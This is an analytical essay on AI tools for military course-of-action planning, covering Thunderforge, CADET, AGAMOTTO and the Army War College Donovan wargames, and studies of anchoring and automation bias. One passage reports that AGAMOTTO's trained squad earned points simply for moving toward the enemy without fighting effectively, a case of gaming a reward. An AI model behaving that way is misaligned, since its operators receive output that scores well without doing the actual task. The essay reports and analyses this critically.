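NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway ran a pilot game, Frontlines of Rasputitsa, on November 28, 2025. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases. In the first, AI played a complete game alone, producing a coherent story but also "critical procedural failures". In the second, people played with help from the AI, which was good at teaching the rules but weak at carrying them out accurately. In the third, the organizers gave the AI the rules in a structured format, and it followed them much better.

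The announcement includes no error counts or descriptions of the failures. But a coherent story that breaks the rules is a problem for a planning staff, because a tired reader may not notice a battalion covering 60 kilometers in an hour in the middle of a well-written paragraph.

NATO's structured format helped, but the Army's structured prompt did harm. These findings are compatible because NATO structured the rules of the game, while the Army officers spelled out one side's moves. The November wargame at the staff college also relied on a strict spreadsheet format and tables of missile probabilities. A sensible approach would be to give the referee precise rules and describe both sides in similar detail.

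The US Air Force plans to use AI far more widely in its wargames, which mostly test new concepts rather than a particular staff's plan. In 2025 it asked companies for systems in which AI agents would represent "every entity" in a game and play against each other, against people or alongside them. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's Studies and Analysis division, said on November 30, 2026, that the tools it uses to explore friendly courses of action "apply equally well" to the enemy side. He also expects adversaries to think differently from Americans, Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*. Reconciling these two statements will take work. If one model plays both sides, the game will have the same blind spot as the architecture Park and colleagues proposed.

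### What criticism adds

Some tools criticize a plan directly, rather than as a by-product of a war game. Thunderforge, the Defense Innovation Unit's project for theater-level planning, includes agents for this purpose.

The best examples concern arithmetic that people neglect. In the sixth turn of the November wargame, the agent's output showed a fuel shortage that the supply planners had missed at a staging base. Officers who wanted drones to watch a target constantly tended to ignore the time each drone needed for refueling and maintenance. Ground and colleagues report that CADET showed how much continuous coverage required. It also marked tasks that overcommitted a unit and tracked unused resources.

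Small Wars Journal reports that the students with AI identified 40 percent more risks and branches than the manual teams. They also played several times as many turns, so they may have found fewer per turn. A commander would still benefit from the higher total, but the extra turns suggest that the gain came from speed rather than sharper criticism.

Criticism of this kind leaves decisions about the plan to people more clearly than a war game does. An officer who learns about a fuel shortage can send more fuel, slow the advance or accept the risk. Kott and colleagues saw CADET's users do this, and it influenced the design. When the program found that a task couldn't start on time, it completed the plan anyway and highlighted the problem, because users often knew a way around it that the program's rules didn't cover.

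### Who is left writing the options?

Surdu claimed that people would generate the options, and people did draw the first sketches. But a commander chooses from the options that remain after testing, so a tool can change the available choices without writing a first draft.

Some of the changes to the plan are improvements. Kott and colleagues also noticed that the problems CADET highlighted often meant the original course of action needed changing. A staff that learns in 20 seconds that its plan needs the same engineers at two bridges will rightly redraw the plan.

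Eliminating a course of action is riskier when the result depends on a disputed assumption. Suppose a commander won't consider an attack that leaves the battalion below 60 percent of its combat power. In the staff-college game, the attack meets that limit in three rows of the table and misses it in the fourth, depending on how well someone expects the artillery and aircraft to work. If the staff sees only the fourth row, it drops a workable option before the commander hears of it. This rarely happened in human war games, since Schmitt and Klein never saw one eliminate a course of action, but a war game that takes 20 minutes a turn could do so routinely.

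The loss estimates themselves can favor conventional plans. CADET's developers began with a published method for predicting casualties, then adjusted its equations until the results matched what officers expected. This made the tool more credible to its users, and the officers may well have been right. But it also meant that they couldn't learn from the program that an unusual attack would cause fewer losses than they believed.

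Simulations also favor plans whose actions they can represent. AGAMOTTO, a prototype from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, lets the leader of a small unit draw a route on a map and watch a simulated squad of about ten soldiers follow it. The simulated soldiers can't scout ahead, take cover inside buildings or call for artillery (Corbett, 2026). The results are still useful for estimating how long a march will take or at what range shooting will start. But if a leader compared a direct attack with a plan to scout first and then move through buildings, the simulation would show the direct attack much as intended and leave out most of the other plan's advantages.

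The same thing could happen to the brigade at the river. Sending infantry over the railway bridge at night depends on surprise. If the simulator gives the enemy a perfect view, the infantry will take heavy losses in the simulation, and the tank attack on Bridge 2 will look better than it should. Niewood says the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate", so even a well-funded service currently has this problem. Planners who see several such plans fail in the simulator may stop proposing them, and the tool will then have influenced which plans people draw up.

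Whether staffs really adapt in this way is unknown. The closest evidence comes from an experiment at Fort Leavenworth, where one team of eight officers planned by hand and another used CADET with other aids. The experimenters were worried about predictable, by-the-book plans, but Kott and colleagues report finding no sign of them. They also report that the two teams' products were of similar quality and that the aided team finished much faster. They add that a fast tool could encourage unconventional ideas by letting planners try them quickly. That is plausible, but comparing one pair of teams isn't enough to establish it, and an effect that builds up over months wouldn't appear in one exercise.

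A tool that tests plans is hardest to distinguish from one that generates them when it also proposes better plans. DARPA's RAID program built software that predicted the moves of live human opponents. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) treats this as a success and credits the software with giving a clearer view of both the enemy's moves and "the most appropriate friendly counter-moves." A planner who accepts one of these counter-moves replaces part of the original plan with the software's.

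Commander's Associate was the part of Deep Green in which people were supposed to draw their plans, but a DARPA document quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid* also lists "automated course of action generation" among the possible technologies for it. In another DARPA program, engineers connected CADET to FOX-GA, the genetic algorithm that generated options for brigades, so that CADET completed plans written by a machine rather than by people.

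AGAMOTTO is meant to propose plans as well, but its early results are poor. Corbett tried five versions of trial-and-error training to teach software how a squad should attack and destroy an enemy squad. None produced an acceptable plan. The three versions with the highest scores recorded no casualties on either side, which means the squad never fought effectively. Corbett thinks the software settled too early on a mediocre approach. The scoring may have contributed, because the squad earned points just for moving closer to the enemy.

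Corbett's next idea, still untested, is to start the training from the leader's own plan and let the software improve it. This would make good use of the plan people have already written and should save a lot of time, but it would also tend to keep the software near the leader's idea. A leader who drew a frontal attack might get back a better frontal attack. That would help a unit with an hour to plan, but a staff that needs three distinguishable options would have to count both versions as one.

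## Thunderforge and its place in theater-level planning

Most of the tools described so far serve a squad, a brigade or a crew of battle managers. The Pentagon wants Thunderforge to draft, criticize and simulate plans for headquarters responsible for a whole region.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, runs Thunderforge. In March 2025 it awarded a prototype contract to Scale AI, a San Francisco company that supplies training data and software to AI developers and governments. According to Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025), Microsoft provides language models, and the defense company Anduril is connecting Scale AI's model to the simulation part of its Lattice software. Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* does not give the contract's value, which was not disclosed.

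The first users are Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, which direct US forces from every service in their regions. Their planning is far slower than a brigade's. Scale AI's white paper *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), which has the fullest public description of Thunderforge, estimates that a theater plan can take two years to write and that even small changes can take months. In a crisis, staffs work much faster by adapting existing concepts.

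A theater staff rarely plans from scratch. If AI agents rework a plan that people finished two years ago, the agents come after the original planners but possibly before the planners who now have to update it. The order depends on whether the current planners draft their own changes before they see the agents' version.

### What the Defense Innovation Unit asked for

DIU invited proposals in the summer of 2024. DefenseScoop's *DIU wants to buy generative AI tech for Thunderforge initiative* quotes the solicitation, which called for systems that would process information quickly, draft planning products and "ultimately" help generate options. The word "ultimately" suggests that DIU saw generating options as a later goal than the other two, although a single word is weak evidence.

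The more detailed requirements included draft operations plans and orders, automated wargaming against likely enemy actions, and a comparison of each option's advantages, disadvantages and risks. Staff had to be able to review, change and compare the software's output. ExecutiveGov's *DIU Seeking Gen AI Solutions to Accelerate, Enhance DOD Joint Planning* lists four required areas, one of which combines COA development with wargaming. These are different steps in the planning process, so a staff could write every option itself and use the software only for wargaming, or it could let the software do both.

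DIU's description at the time of the award didn't make clear whether planners or the software would come up with the courses of action. As DevX's *Defense Innovation Unit launches Thunderforge AI project* summarizes it, the software would let planners "generate multiple courses of action" and then wargame them with AI. That could mean that a planner types a request and receives three finished options, or that a planner draws three options and the software fills in the details.

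DIU and Scale AI told reporters that Thunderforge would automate staff processes, help draft plans and run AI war games of alternative courses of action, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* lists its intended uses as campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment. Campaign development clearly involves writing courses of action, but allocating resources such as ships and aircraft may only mean completing a plan whose main idea people have already chosen.

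### Critics or authors?

IEEE Spectrum described Thunderforge in 2025 mainly as a tool for critiquing war plans that people have already written. The article, excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, describes several AI agents that analyze a plan in parallel from the viewpoint of different military domains and flag weaknesses that human planners neglected. For a plan to reinforce an island, a logistics agent might flag that troops and ammunition need the same pier on the same day, while an air defense agent might report that nothing protects the pier.

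In the same article, Dan Tadross, who leads Scale AI's public sector business, describes a different arrangement. Tadross wants to move operators from "in the loop", which for Tadross means micromanaging one process, to "on the loop", where they apply their judgment to "the options generated". Colonel Ohlund used "on the loop" in a similar way in the Air Force trials. Tadross's description implies that the software generates options before people judge them.

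By January 2026, Scale AI was stating this more openly. It writes that in a future force built around agents, agents rather than people will make the "first pass" at many planning steps. The agents will propose options, and people will set the intent, judge the results and accept the risk. The company also says that Thunderforge is mainly for steps that demand more expertise, including COA development, rather than for paperwork such as staff estimates, which language models already handle easily.

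The differences between these accounts may reflect who gave them and why, rather than a shift in the software's role from critiquing plans to writing them between 2024 and 2026. A government office buying software for war planning has reason to emphasize human judgment, while a company selling it has reason to emphasize what the software can do alone. The same agents could also both critique and write plans.

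Bryce Goodman, who leads Thunderforge at DIU, told IEEE Spectrum about a risk that applies to both. A language model might write a convincing plan that, on closer inspection, sends a warship through Australia. A simulator with a decent map would catch that error. It would be much less help with a plan that flies bombers from a country whose government hasn't agreed to host them, unless someone had entered that fact.

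### A hundred thousand versions of one plan

Scale AI explains simulation better than any other part of Thunderforge. One of the first tools it is connecting is SAFE-SiM, a DARPA simulator that covers operations from the seabed to space and runs faster than real time. The Pentagon has hundreds of such models, but many need a specialist to run them and can take days to finish. According to the white paper, rigorous modeling is often the first part of the joint planning process that staffs abandon in a crisis.

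Thunderforge would give planners access to the simulators in three layers:

- A planner asks a question in ordinary language.
- Agents turn the question into instructions for a simulator and summarize what comes back.
- The simulator itself runs an existing, tested model, so the language model does not invent the outcome of the battle.

Used this way, the software runs after the planners have done their work, and the case for it is strong. If a staff would otherwise skip the modeling, an automated test adds a check to a plan that might have had none, without replacing anyone's judgment.

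The main weakness is that planners use the models without a specialist. Scale AI expects the analysts who now load data and extract results to move on to harder problems. But an analyst who has run a model for years knows which questions it answers badly, and a planner typing into a text box may not.

The agents are also designed to read the test results, change some of the variables and start more runs to explore other courses of action. Scale AI describes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of permutations, from which the system presents planners with a "structured set" of options.

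That number may indicate very little about variety. Suppose planners write a single plan to defend a chain of islands, and the agents vary 11 details, such as where the tanker aircraft land or when the submarines sail. With three settings for each detail, there are 177,147 (3^11) versions of the plan. All of them could share the same main idea, and the five best might differ only in where the tankers land. FOX-GA's developers dealt with this by sorting plans into families. The white paper's description of the planning system doesn't explain how the software chooses which options to present or how it keeps them distinguishable.

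In this example, people wrote the first plan, but a machine would generate the other four options on the commander's screen. How much those four differ from the human plan determines whether this counts as testing that plan or generating new ones.

| Function | Described by | Placement at COA development |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing documents | DefenseScoop, quoting the solicitation | None, although the tool runs before the planners at mission analysis if they read its summary first |
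| Drafting plans and orders | DefenseScoop, Breaking Defense | After, if the staff has already chosen a COA, and before if the draft contains the first one |
| Generating several COAs | DevX | Before, or alongside on call |
| Criticizing a plan from different domains | beSpacific | After |
| Simulating COAs | Scale AI, Breaking Defense | After, if people wrote the COAs |
| Varying a plan and presenting the best versions | Scale AI | After for the original plan, and before for any version that planners see before writing their own alternatives |

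### Pacific Sentry

The first known test of Thunderforge with a working headquarters took place during Pacific Sentry 2025. In this annual exercise, Indo-Pacific Command and its subordinate headquarters face a simulated enemy, and success helps the subordinate headquarters be certified as ready for combat.

In Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, described an exercise in two halves. In the first, in April, the staff used reasoning models that were already available. For the second, it planned to add Thunderforge's modeling, simulation and assessment of courses of action. The second half was probably the June tabletop exercise in which, according to the IEEE Spectrum article, the command tested some of Thunderforge's abilities.

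Stephenson said of language models in general, "We're using it now for courses-of-action assessment." Assessment takes place once options exist, so the software is used after someone has written them. Planners probably wrote them, since Stephenson did not mention machine-written options, but this isn't certain from the interview. Stephenson also hoped that AI would eventually help the command understand what was happening during a fight, which is a different job from planning.

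The interview took place before the second half began, so it describes intentions for Thunderforge rather than results. Officials don't appear to have published an account of what the agents found, whether they were right, or whether anyone changed a plan because of them. IEEE Spectrum's article, which came out after the June test, still described the project as in its early stages.

Even a good result would have been hard to interpret, because an exercise that certifies headquarters for combat isn't designed as an experiment. Defense One's account mentions no second staff working on the same problem without AI as a comparison.

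This evidence best supports placing Thunderforge after the planners in the workflow. That placement fits the one official description of how the command was using AI, as well as the functions that DIU and journalists have described most concretely. The case for placing it before the planners rests mainly on Scale AI's account of what the system should become. Planners could also consult it while they write, since the interface accepts questions in ordinary language, but nobody has described a staff doing so. Nobody has described people and agents writing separate sets of options for later comparison, either.

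DIU has not disclosed several facts that would settle the matter: whether planners must write an option before they open the agents' output, how many AI-generated options reach the commander, and whether the system records who wrote each option.

### The 36 percent claim

In the autumn of 2026, Scale AI advertised an eBook for combatant command staffs with the claim that planning teams had completed mission analysis 36 percent faster than control groups. The fullest version of the claim is in *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a Breaking Defense item promoting the eBook. It attributes the result to independent tests by "a leading defense research organization" and says the quality of the teams' work was equal or higher.

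The item doesn't name the organization, and neither the organization nor Scale AI seems to have published a report of the tests. The use of control groups is encouraging, because the Army staff-college trial of mission analysis compared only one pair of teams. But without a report, outsiders can't check how many teams took part, how experienced they were or who judged the quality.

It is unclear whether the teams used Thunderforge. The advertising promises real-world results from the project, but Scale AI also sells Donovan, a product the Army War College has used in a war game.

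Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page on Defense One's website, advertises a 36 percent reduction in "strategic and operational planning time," whereas the original claim covered only mission analysis, one of the seven steps in joint planning. There is no published breakdown of how theater staffs divide their time, but the Army guideline that Pitts cites allots 30 percent to mission analysis. If that share held in a theater headquarters and nothing else changed, the whole process would be about 11 percent shorter (0.30 × 0.36 = 0.108). A staff with ten weeks to plan would save a little over one week. To save the advertised 3.6 weeks, the staff would also have to complete the other six steps 36 percent faster on average.

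The result has even less bearing on the promise to test more courses of action. A team could finish mission analysis in two-thirds of the usual time and then write one serious plan and the two throwaways that Brender describes. The 36 percent figure doesn't measure how many options there were, how much they differed, or whether people or software wrote them.

A faster mission analysis might still help, because a staff could spend the saved week seriously considering a third option. But the planners might also understand the problem less well, the same risk as with the two-person team at the staff college. Testing either possibility would require following the teams through COA development.

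Scale AI itself writes in its policy brief *Agentic Warfare* that experiments with AI in war games have produced "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine or purchasing. The company wants every major war game that uses AI to compare staffs with and without agents, and to measure the quality of their courses of action as well as their speed. The brief may predate the 36 percent test, but the criticism still applies because the result has no public report.

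Such trials would be an improvement, but comparing staffs with and without agents could show that the software helps without showing when in the process to use it. Testing that would require a third group. One staff would work without agents, one would see the agents' options first, and one would write its own options before seeing any from the agents.

### Status at the end of 2026

In January 2026, Scale AI reported that testing was under way at both commands. In July, *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), a Scale AI paper for European governments, described agentic systems as "piloted today" in one passage and "already working in U.S. combatant commands" in another. The paper left operational evidence to later papers. The October item about the eBook described the technology as deployed at the two commands through Thunderforge.

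All these descriptions are consistent with a prototype in trial use, and they don't establish that either command has relied on Thunderforge for a real war plan. Scale AI said in January that plans that update themselves from live sensor data were "not yet a capability".

The 2024 solicitation allowed for a follow-on production contract that other parts of the Defense Department could also use and that could be much larger than the prototype. DIU also planned to extend Thunderforge to more combatant commands if it met expectations. Neither step appears to have been announced by the end of 2026.

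Scale AI won a $500 million Pentagon contract in May to sift data and assist decisions, as Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reported. The contract expanded a $100 million agreement from September 2025, six months after the Thunderforge award. Some of the money may pay for planning software, but the contract doesn't show that Thunderforge has moved beyond the prototype stage.

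*Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*, a brief from the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, mistakenly lists Thunderforge among DARPA's programs. The confusion may have arisen because DARPA supplied the SAFE-SiM simulator.

Thunderforge's first two users are also helping to lead Agent Network, and it is unclear how the two systems will divide the work. If a headquarters uses both, its planners could receive options from two systems before drafting any of their own.

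## How the order of work changes the options a staff produces

Several of the officers and researchers who have tested language models in planning want people to think or write before they see the machine's output. Their argument has three premises:

1. People move toward a proposal they have already seen.
2. A staff that sees machine options first therefore writes fewer options of its own, or options that are more alike.
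3. The commander then has less to choose from.

Each premise could be true even if the next is false. A planner may copy the machine's first option and still invent two good alternatives, and a commander who finds the options too limited can ask for more.

Anchoring or automation bias could make the first premise true. Anchoring is the tendency of later judgments to stay close to the first proposal seen. Any first proposal can cause it, including a colonel's sketch on a whiteboard. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment, so it depends on people knowing that a machine produced the output. Having planners write their own plan before they see the machine's should reduce anchoring, because they already have another proposal in hand. It gives less protection against automation bias, because a planner can still drop a good plan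 when the computer recommends something else.

### "The machine said it was okay"

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes the best-known military example, a war game at the US Army War College on July 18, 2025. The players were on a course for the staffs of theater armies, the Army headquarters that cover whole regions, and the game concerned the Pacific. One team had Donovan, an assistant from Scale AI that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

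The organizers discouraged the team from using AI at the outset, but the team asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed, still early in the game. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. Thirty minutes into play, the players realized it was flawed. One of them deferred to it anyway, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the recommendation anchored the team, delayed the changes it needed and nearly caused it to lose the game.

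The remark is better evidence of automation bias than of anchoring, because the players already knew what was wrong with the plan and one of them cited the plan's source as a reason to keep it. Anchoring may explain the lost half hour, but a plausible plan may also take that long to fail, and one with the same flaw might have lasted just as long if a major had written it.

The organizers' caution came from earlier experiments, including a weeklong classified game in late May 2025 that Barry and Wilcox described in an issue paper, *Centaur in Training*. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff 2025) summarizes its findings. Donovan could not calculate, so when someone asked how long a movement would take, it gave a guess based on its data. It also reasoned poorly about geography and retained little from earlier exchanges. The college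 therefore knew by July that the tool was weak at the arithmetic needed to identify a shortage of resources, but the team still used it at the first opportunity.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence, which comes from one team in one game, "anecdotal and experiential". They don't report how a team without Donovan handled the same problem, what the players had sketched before they opened the tool, or how many options they considered. The episode slightly supports the first premise and has no bearing on the second.

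Another exercise at the college, on July 1, points partly the other way. Students on a course for Army strategists had to propose a US policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. Either they had moved away from the AI's recommendation or it had never influenced them much.

### Nineteen radiologists and 40 dogs

Experiments outside the military test the first premise more carefully. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues gave 19 veterinary radiologists the same 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 possible findings each X-ray showed. Eleven saw an AI's judgments together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the AI's judgments and could revise their diagnosis.

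The final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91 percent of findings in the first group and 89 percent in the second. The gap looks small partly because most dogs had few of the 33 findings, which left little room for disagreement. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who had judged first.

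Radiologists who saw the AI's judgments from the start also agreed more with each other. They scored 0.55, compared with 0.49 for the others, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Hospitals usually welcome agreement among doctors, but more agreement among planners would narrow the range of alternatives they are supposed to produce.

The anchoring effect was much weaker for flagged findings that needed immediate care, where a mistake could endanger the animal. The two groups' rates were 67 and 65 percent for these findings, and 76 and 65 percent for less serious ones. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into the critical diagnoses. Planners in a real operation might likewise resist an anchor better than students in an exercise, although they would also be more tired.

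The study was small, and it counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10 percent of the time. Most researchers use 5 percent. Picking from a list of 33 findings is also very different from devising a plan to cross a river. Still, the participants were working experts doing their own kind of task, and their choices shifted modestly toward what they had seen.

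*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) describes a much stronger effect, citing research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time even when these were demonstrably wrong. The radiologists followed the AI's mistakes less often. On the findings with the most reliable answers, the rate was 38 percent for those who saw the AI first and 34 percent for those who judged first. Acceptance evidently varies a lot with the task and the people, so the 60 to 80 percent range should be tested on a planning staff before it is applied to one.

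### Fewer ideas, or more of the machine's?

The second premise is about what people write after they have seen a proposal. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people recruited online for arguments supporting a health claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half could use it only after writing three ideas of their own.

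| Measure | Model from the start | Model after three own ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas submitted, on average | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Overlap with the model's ideas (higher means more alike) | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Feeling of ownership, from 1 to 7 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Time spent | 9.6 minutes | 11.9 minutes |

The difference in the number of ideas just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063), although the paper's abstract reports it as a finding. The difference in overlap was significant.

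The rules of the experiment produced some of both differences. People in the second group already had three ideas when the model appeared, so anything they took from it was added to those three. People in the first group could take three ideas from the model and stop, and one of them saw nine machine ideas and submitted three. The second group also wrote its first three ideas before seeing any of the model's text, so those ideas couldn't copy it. This might suit a headquarters, since a rule about writing first would work in the same way, but it is weak evidence about whether early exposure makes people less inventive.

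Qin and colleagues also measured how much the ideas on each person's list differed from one another. They found no significant difference between the groups, and the sign of the test result suggests that the lists from people who had the model from the start were, if anything, slightly more varied. The experiment therefore supports only part of the second premise. People who saw the model's ideas first handed in more of them, but their lists weren't clearly narrower.

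Even when each person's list of options is varied, the lists across a group can become more alike because everyone draws on the same source. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call this "algorithmic monoculture" and fear that armies using shared models will miss deception and surprise. Their argument is conceptual, but product designers have measured a similar effect.

In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) compared people's and language models' ideas for new student products. They represented each idea's meaning as a list of numbers and measured the average distance between ideas in a set. An average of 0 would mean that all the ideas were the same.

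| Source of the ideas | Variety |
|---|---|
| Students on a product design course | 0.773 |
| Four companies' models, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, writing as a range of random characters | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had picked | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o | 0.679 |
| The original GPT-4 | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o, one idea from each separate session | 0.452 |

On average, customers liked the original GPT-4's ideas better than human ideas, and GPT-4's were seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth, but they were less varied as a set. Terwiesch and colleagues also reanalyzed data from three other studies and found the machine sets less varied in every comparison. Most of the later models they tested beat the original GPT-4, and the newest came out in February 2025, so the gap may have narrowed further since then.

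If six officers each ask a chatbot for one course of action in separate conversations, they may receive much the same plan six times and believe that they reached it independently. One officer who asks for six plans in a single conversation will probably get more variety, because the model's input then includes its earlier answers.

This study compares people's ideas with the model's, but it doesn't test the order of work, because nobody in it wrote ideas after reading the model's. The human score is also probably higher than a headquarters would reach, because it comes from many students, while the nine planners in an Army division's plans cell share a room, a boss and a training course.

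Writing first doesn't guarantee variety either. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) asked 486 people in Britain for new uses of the sensors in cars. Everyone first wrote an idea without AI, and the next step varied by group. Staff from a car maker's innovation department rated the final ideas without a computer's help.

| After the person wrote an idea | Quality | Variety |
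|---|---|---|
| The model rewrote it | 3.11 | 0.309 |
| The model asked questions about it | 2.96 | 0.379 |
| The model offered suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 |
| The person used an ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 |
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 |

Having the model rewrite people's ideas produced the best ideas but the least varied set. The researchers closely read 20 conversations from each of the four AI groups and found that 18 of the 20 people whose ideas the model rewrote simply accepted the new version. People put in more effort when the model asked them questions. One person had proposed using car cameras for video calls, learned from the exchange that the cameras work in low light, and turned the idea into a personal security system. People who answered questions also rated the work as more demanding, at 60 out of 100 compared with 41 in the rewriting group.

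A second experiment, in which 640 people worked on product ideas, confirmed most of this. Questions again left the set of ideas more varied than a single rewrite did, but not clearly more varied than when the model led people through several steps.

A planner who sketches an attack on Bridge 2, pastes it into a tool and briefs whatever comes back is working the way the rewriting group did. The record would correctly show that a person wrote first, but if three planners did this with three different sketches, the finished options could still be more alike than the sketches. A tool that responded with a question, such as what happens if the enemy destroys the bridge, would probably reduce the variety of options less, but it would also make more work for the planner.

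### Three bridges or one

A headquarters can't tell from the number of options whether they are narrowing, so it has to count something else. The brigade at the river, for example, could produce two different sets of three options. In the first set, the brigade attacks Bridge 2, sends infantry over Bridge 3 or repairs Bridge 4. In the second, it attacks Bridge 2 in all three options, which differ only in whether the first infantry battalion, the second infantry battalion or the tanks lead.

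| Count | Three bridges | One bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 3 | 3 |
| Different crossings | 3 | 1 |
| Pairs of options that use different crossings | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Options left if the enemy destroys Bridge 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Chance that every option fails, if each bridge has a 30 percent chance of being unusable | 2.7% | 30% |

The last row multiplies 0.3 by itself three times for the first set and uses it once for the second. The 30 percent is invented, and the calculation assumes the bridges close independently. If one night of heavy rain could close all of them, the first set would lose much of its advantage.

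Suppose the tool supplies the three attacks on Bridge 2 before the planners write anything, and they add the infantry crossing over Bridge 3. The commander receives four options, one more than the planners would have written alone, but the number of different crossings falls from three to two. A report on the trial could still truthfully claim a 33 percent increase in options.

Two attacks on Bridge 2 may differ in important ways if one relies on tanks at dusk and the other on infantry who slip across at 03:00. Before planners see any options, they should therefore agree on which feature they will use to count different ones, much as FOX-GA's developers defined their families in advance.

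A high count of distinct options can also include unworkable plans. Terwiesch and colleagues found that the further a human idea was from the nearest machine idea, the less customers wanted to buy it, so some of the variety that machines lose isn't worth keeping.

### What reaches the commander

None of these experiments had anyone in the commander's position, so the third premise rests on a few cases and on reasoning. If the staff brings two crossings instead of three, the commander has fewer to choose from, unless the commander thinks of another or asks the staff for more.

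Sending a staff back to write new courses of action is hard once planning is well under way. *21st Century Operations and the Art of War Gaming* describes a US headquarters in Iraq that was planning how to advise and train Iraqi divisions. A visiting team from Fort Leavenworth noticed that the courses of action hardly differed and told the three senior planners, who all felt that the process was too far along to go back and write better ones. The visitors worked on improving the war game instead.

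No AI took part in that planning, but the case shows that a staff can keep a narrow set of options even after somebody notices that it is narrow. The same would presumably happen if an AI had narrowed the set. By the time the sketches reach a commander, the staff has arranged its timetable around them.

The commander can also end up with fewer options when the planners write first. A staff might draft three different crossings, then see a more polished machine plan and quietly drop the two of their own that look weakest. That would be automation bias, and it would be visible only in the saved drafts.

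### Reasons to look at the machine's options early

Schmitt and Klein saw planners settle on a favorite option early and pad it out, so planners who write their options before seeing the machine's may just anchor on their own first idea rather than on the machine's output.

AI might even widen a narrow set of options. War Room (2024), an Army War College publication, contrasts an AI adviser that doesn't tire with the "hastily created menus" of options that exhausted officers write. AI is likely to help most where planners know least, and Chapa and Cantu found that students were also most willing to ask for its help there.

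*AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) gives the most detailed example. Denzel was one of the planners at the headquarters of US Forces Japan who used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and other models during real campaign planning. They asked the models for ways to define the command's roles and missions. Each answer was tidy but failed in a different place, usually because it favored one role at the expense of another. Because generating a new version took almost no effort, the planners could collect several and study where they failed. They eventually recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own mission, instead of forcing them into one scheme.

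Denzel adds that comparing many competent versions exposes plans that only appear distinct, which would help against padding. But the method worked in Japan because planners looked for flaws in the machine's answers. Denzel has also watched staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as a substitute for a decision. The article is one participant's account, and nobody tried to solve the same problem without the models.

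The War College's July 1 exercise is a counterexample. Neither the students' proposals on the Chinese cyberattack nor Donovan's responses mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf blame a basic inability of generative AI to reason about situations without precedent, which they argue no amount of prompting will overcome. The exercise is an odd basis for that claim, because a crisis between China and the United States that affects Taiwan is among the best-documented possibilities in military writing. More likely, nobody asked Donovan what the proposals had left out. The article doesn't mention anyone doing so.

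How the staff sets up the tool therefore matters a great deal. A headquarters with access to several companies' models could pool the courses of action those models generate, as the product study did with ideas, though someone would still have to remove duplicates.

A different objection is that people who commit to a judgment early may reject good advice. The radiologists who judged first later changed only 70 of their 10,560 findings. Those changes made up about 5 percent of the cases in which they and the AI disagreed. Yet the AI was 94 percent accurate, compared with 91 percent for the radiologists who saw its advice from the start and 90 percent for those who judged first. Those who judged first also rated the advice as less useful than the other group did.

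Whether this stubbornness costs anything depends on how often the machine is right. On the findings with the most reliable answers, the results were as follows:

| | Saw the AI first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Seeing the AI's judgments first raised diagnostic accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4 when the AI was wrong. The two effects cancel out if the AI is right two-thirds of the time (2 × 2/3 = 4 × 1/3). If it is right more often than that, showing its judgments first produces more correct diagnoses. The margins of error are about as large as the differences, so this is a rough guide at best.

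The objection is weaker for planning than for medicine, because a staff that has written three options can add a good machine option as a fourth without dropping any of its own. A veterinarian deciding whether a dog has a finding has to give up their own answer to accept a different one from the AI.

Time pressure may be the best reason to have the AI generate options before the staff does. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied when people could use a language model and how long they had to write an essay. Under time pressure, people who had the model from the start wrote the best essays, and those who received it late gained little. With enough time, late access worked best, and early access tended to make the essays worse than having no model.

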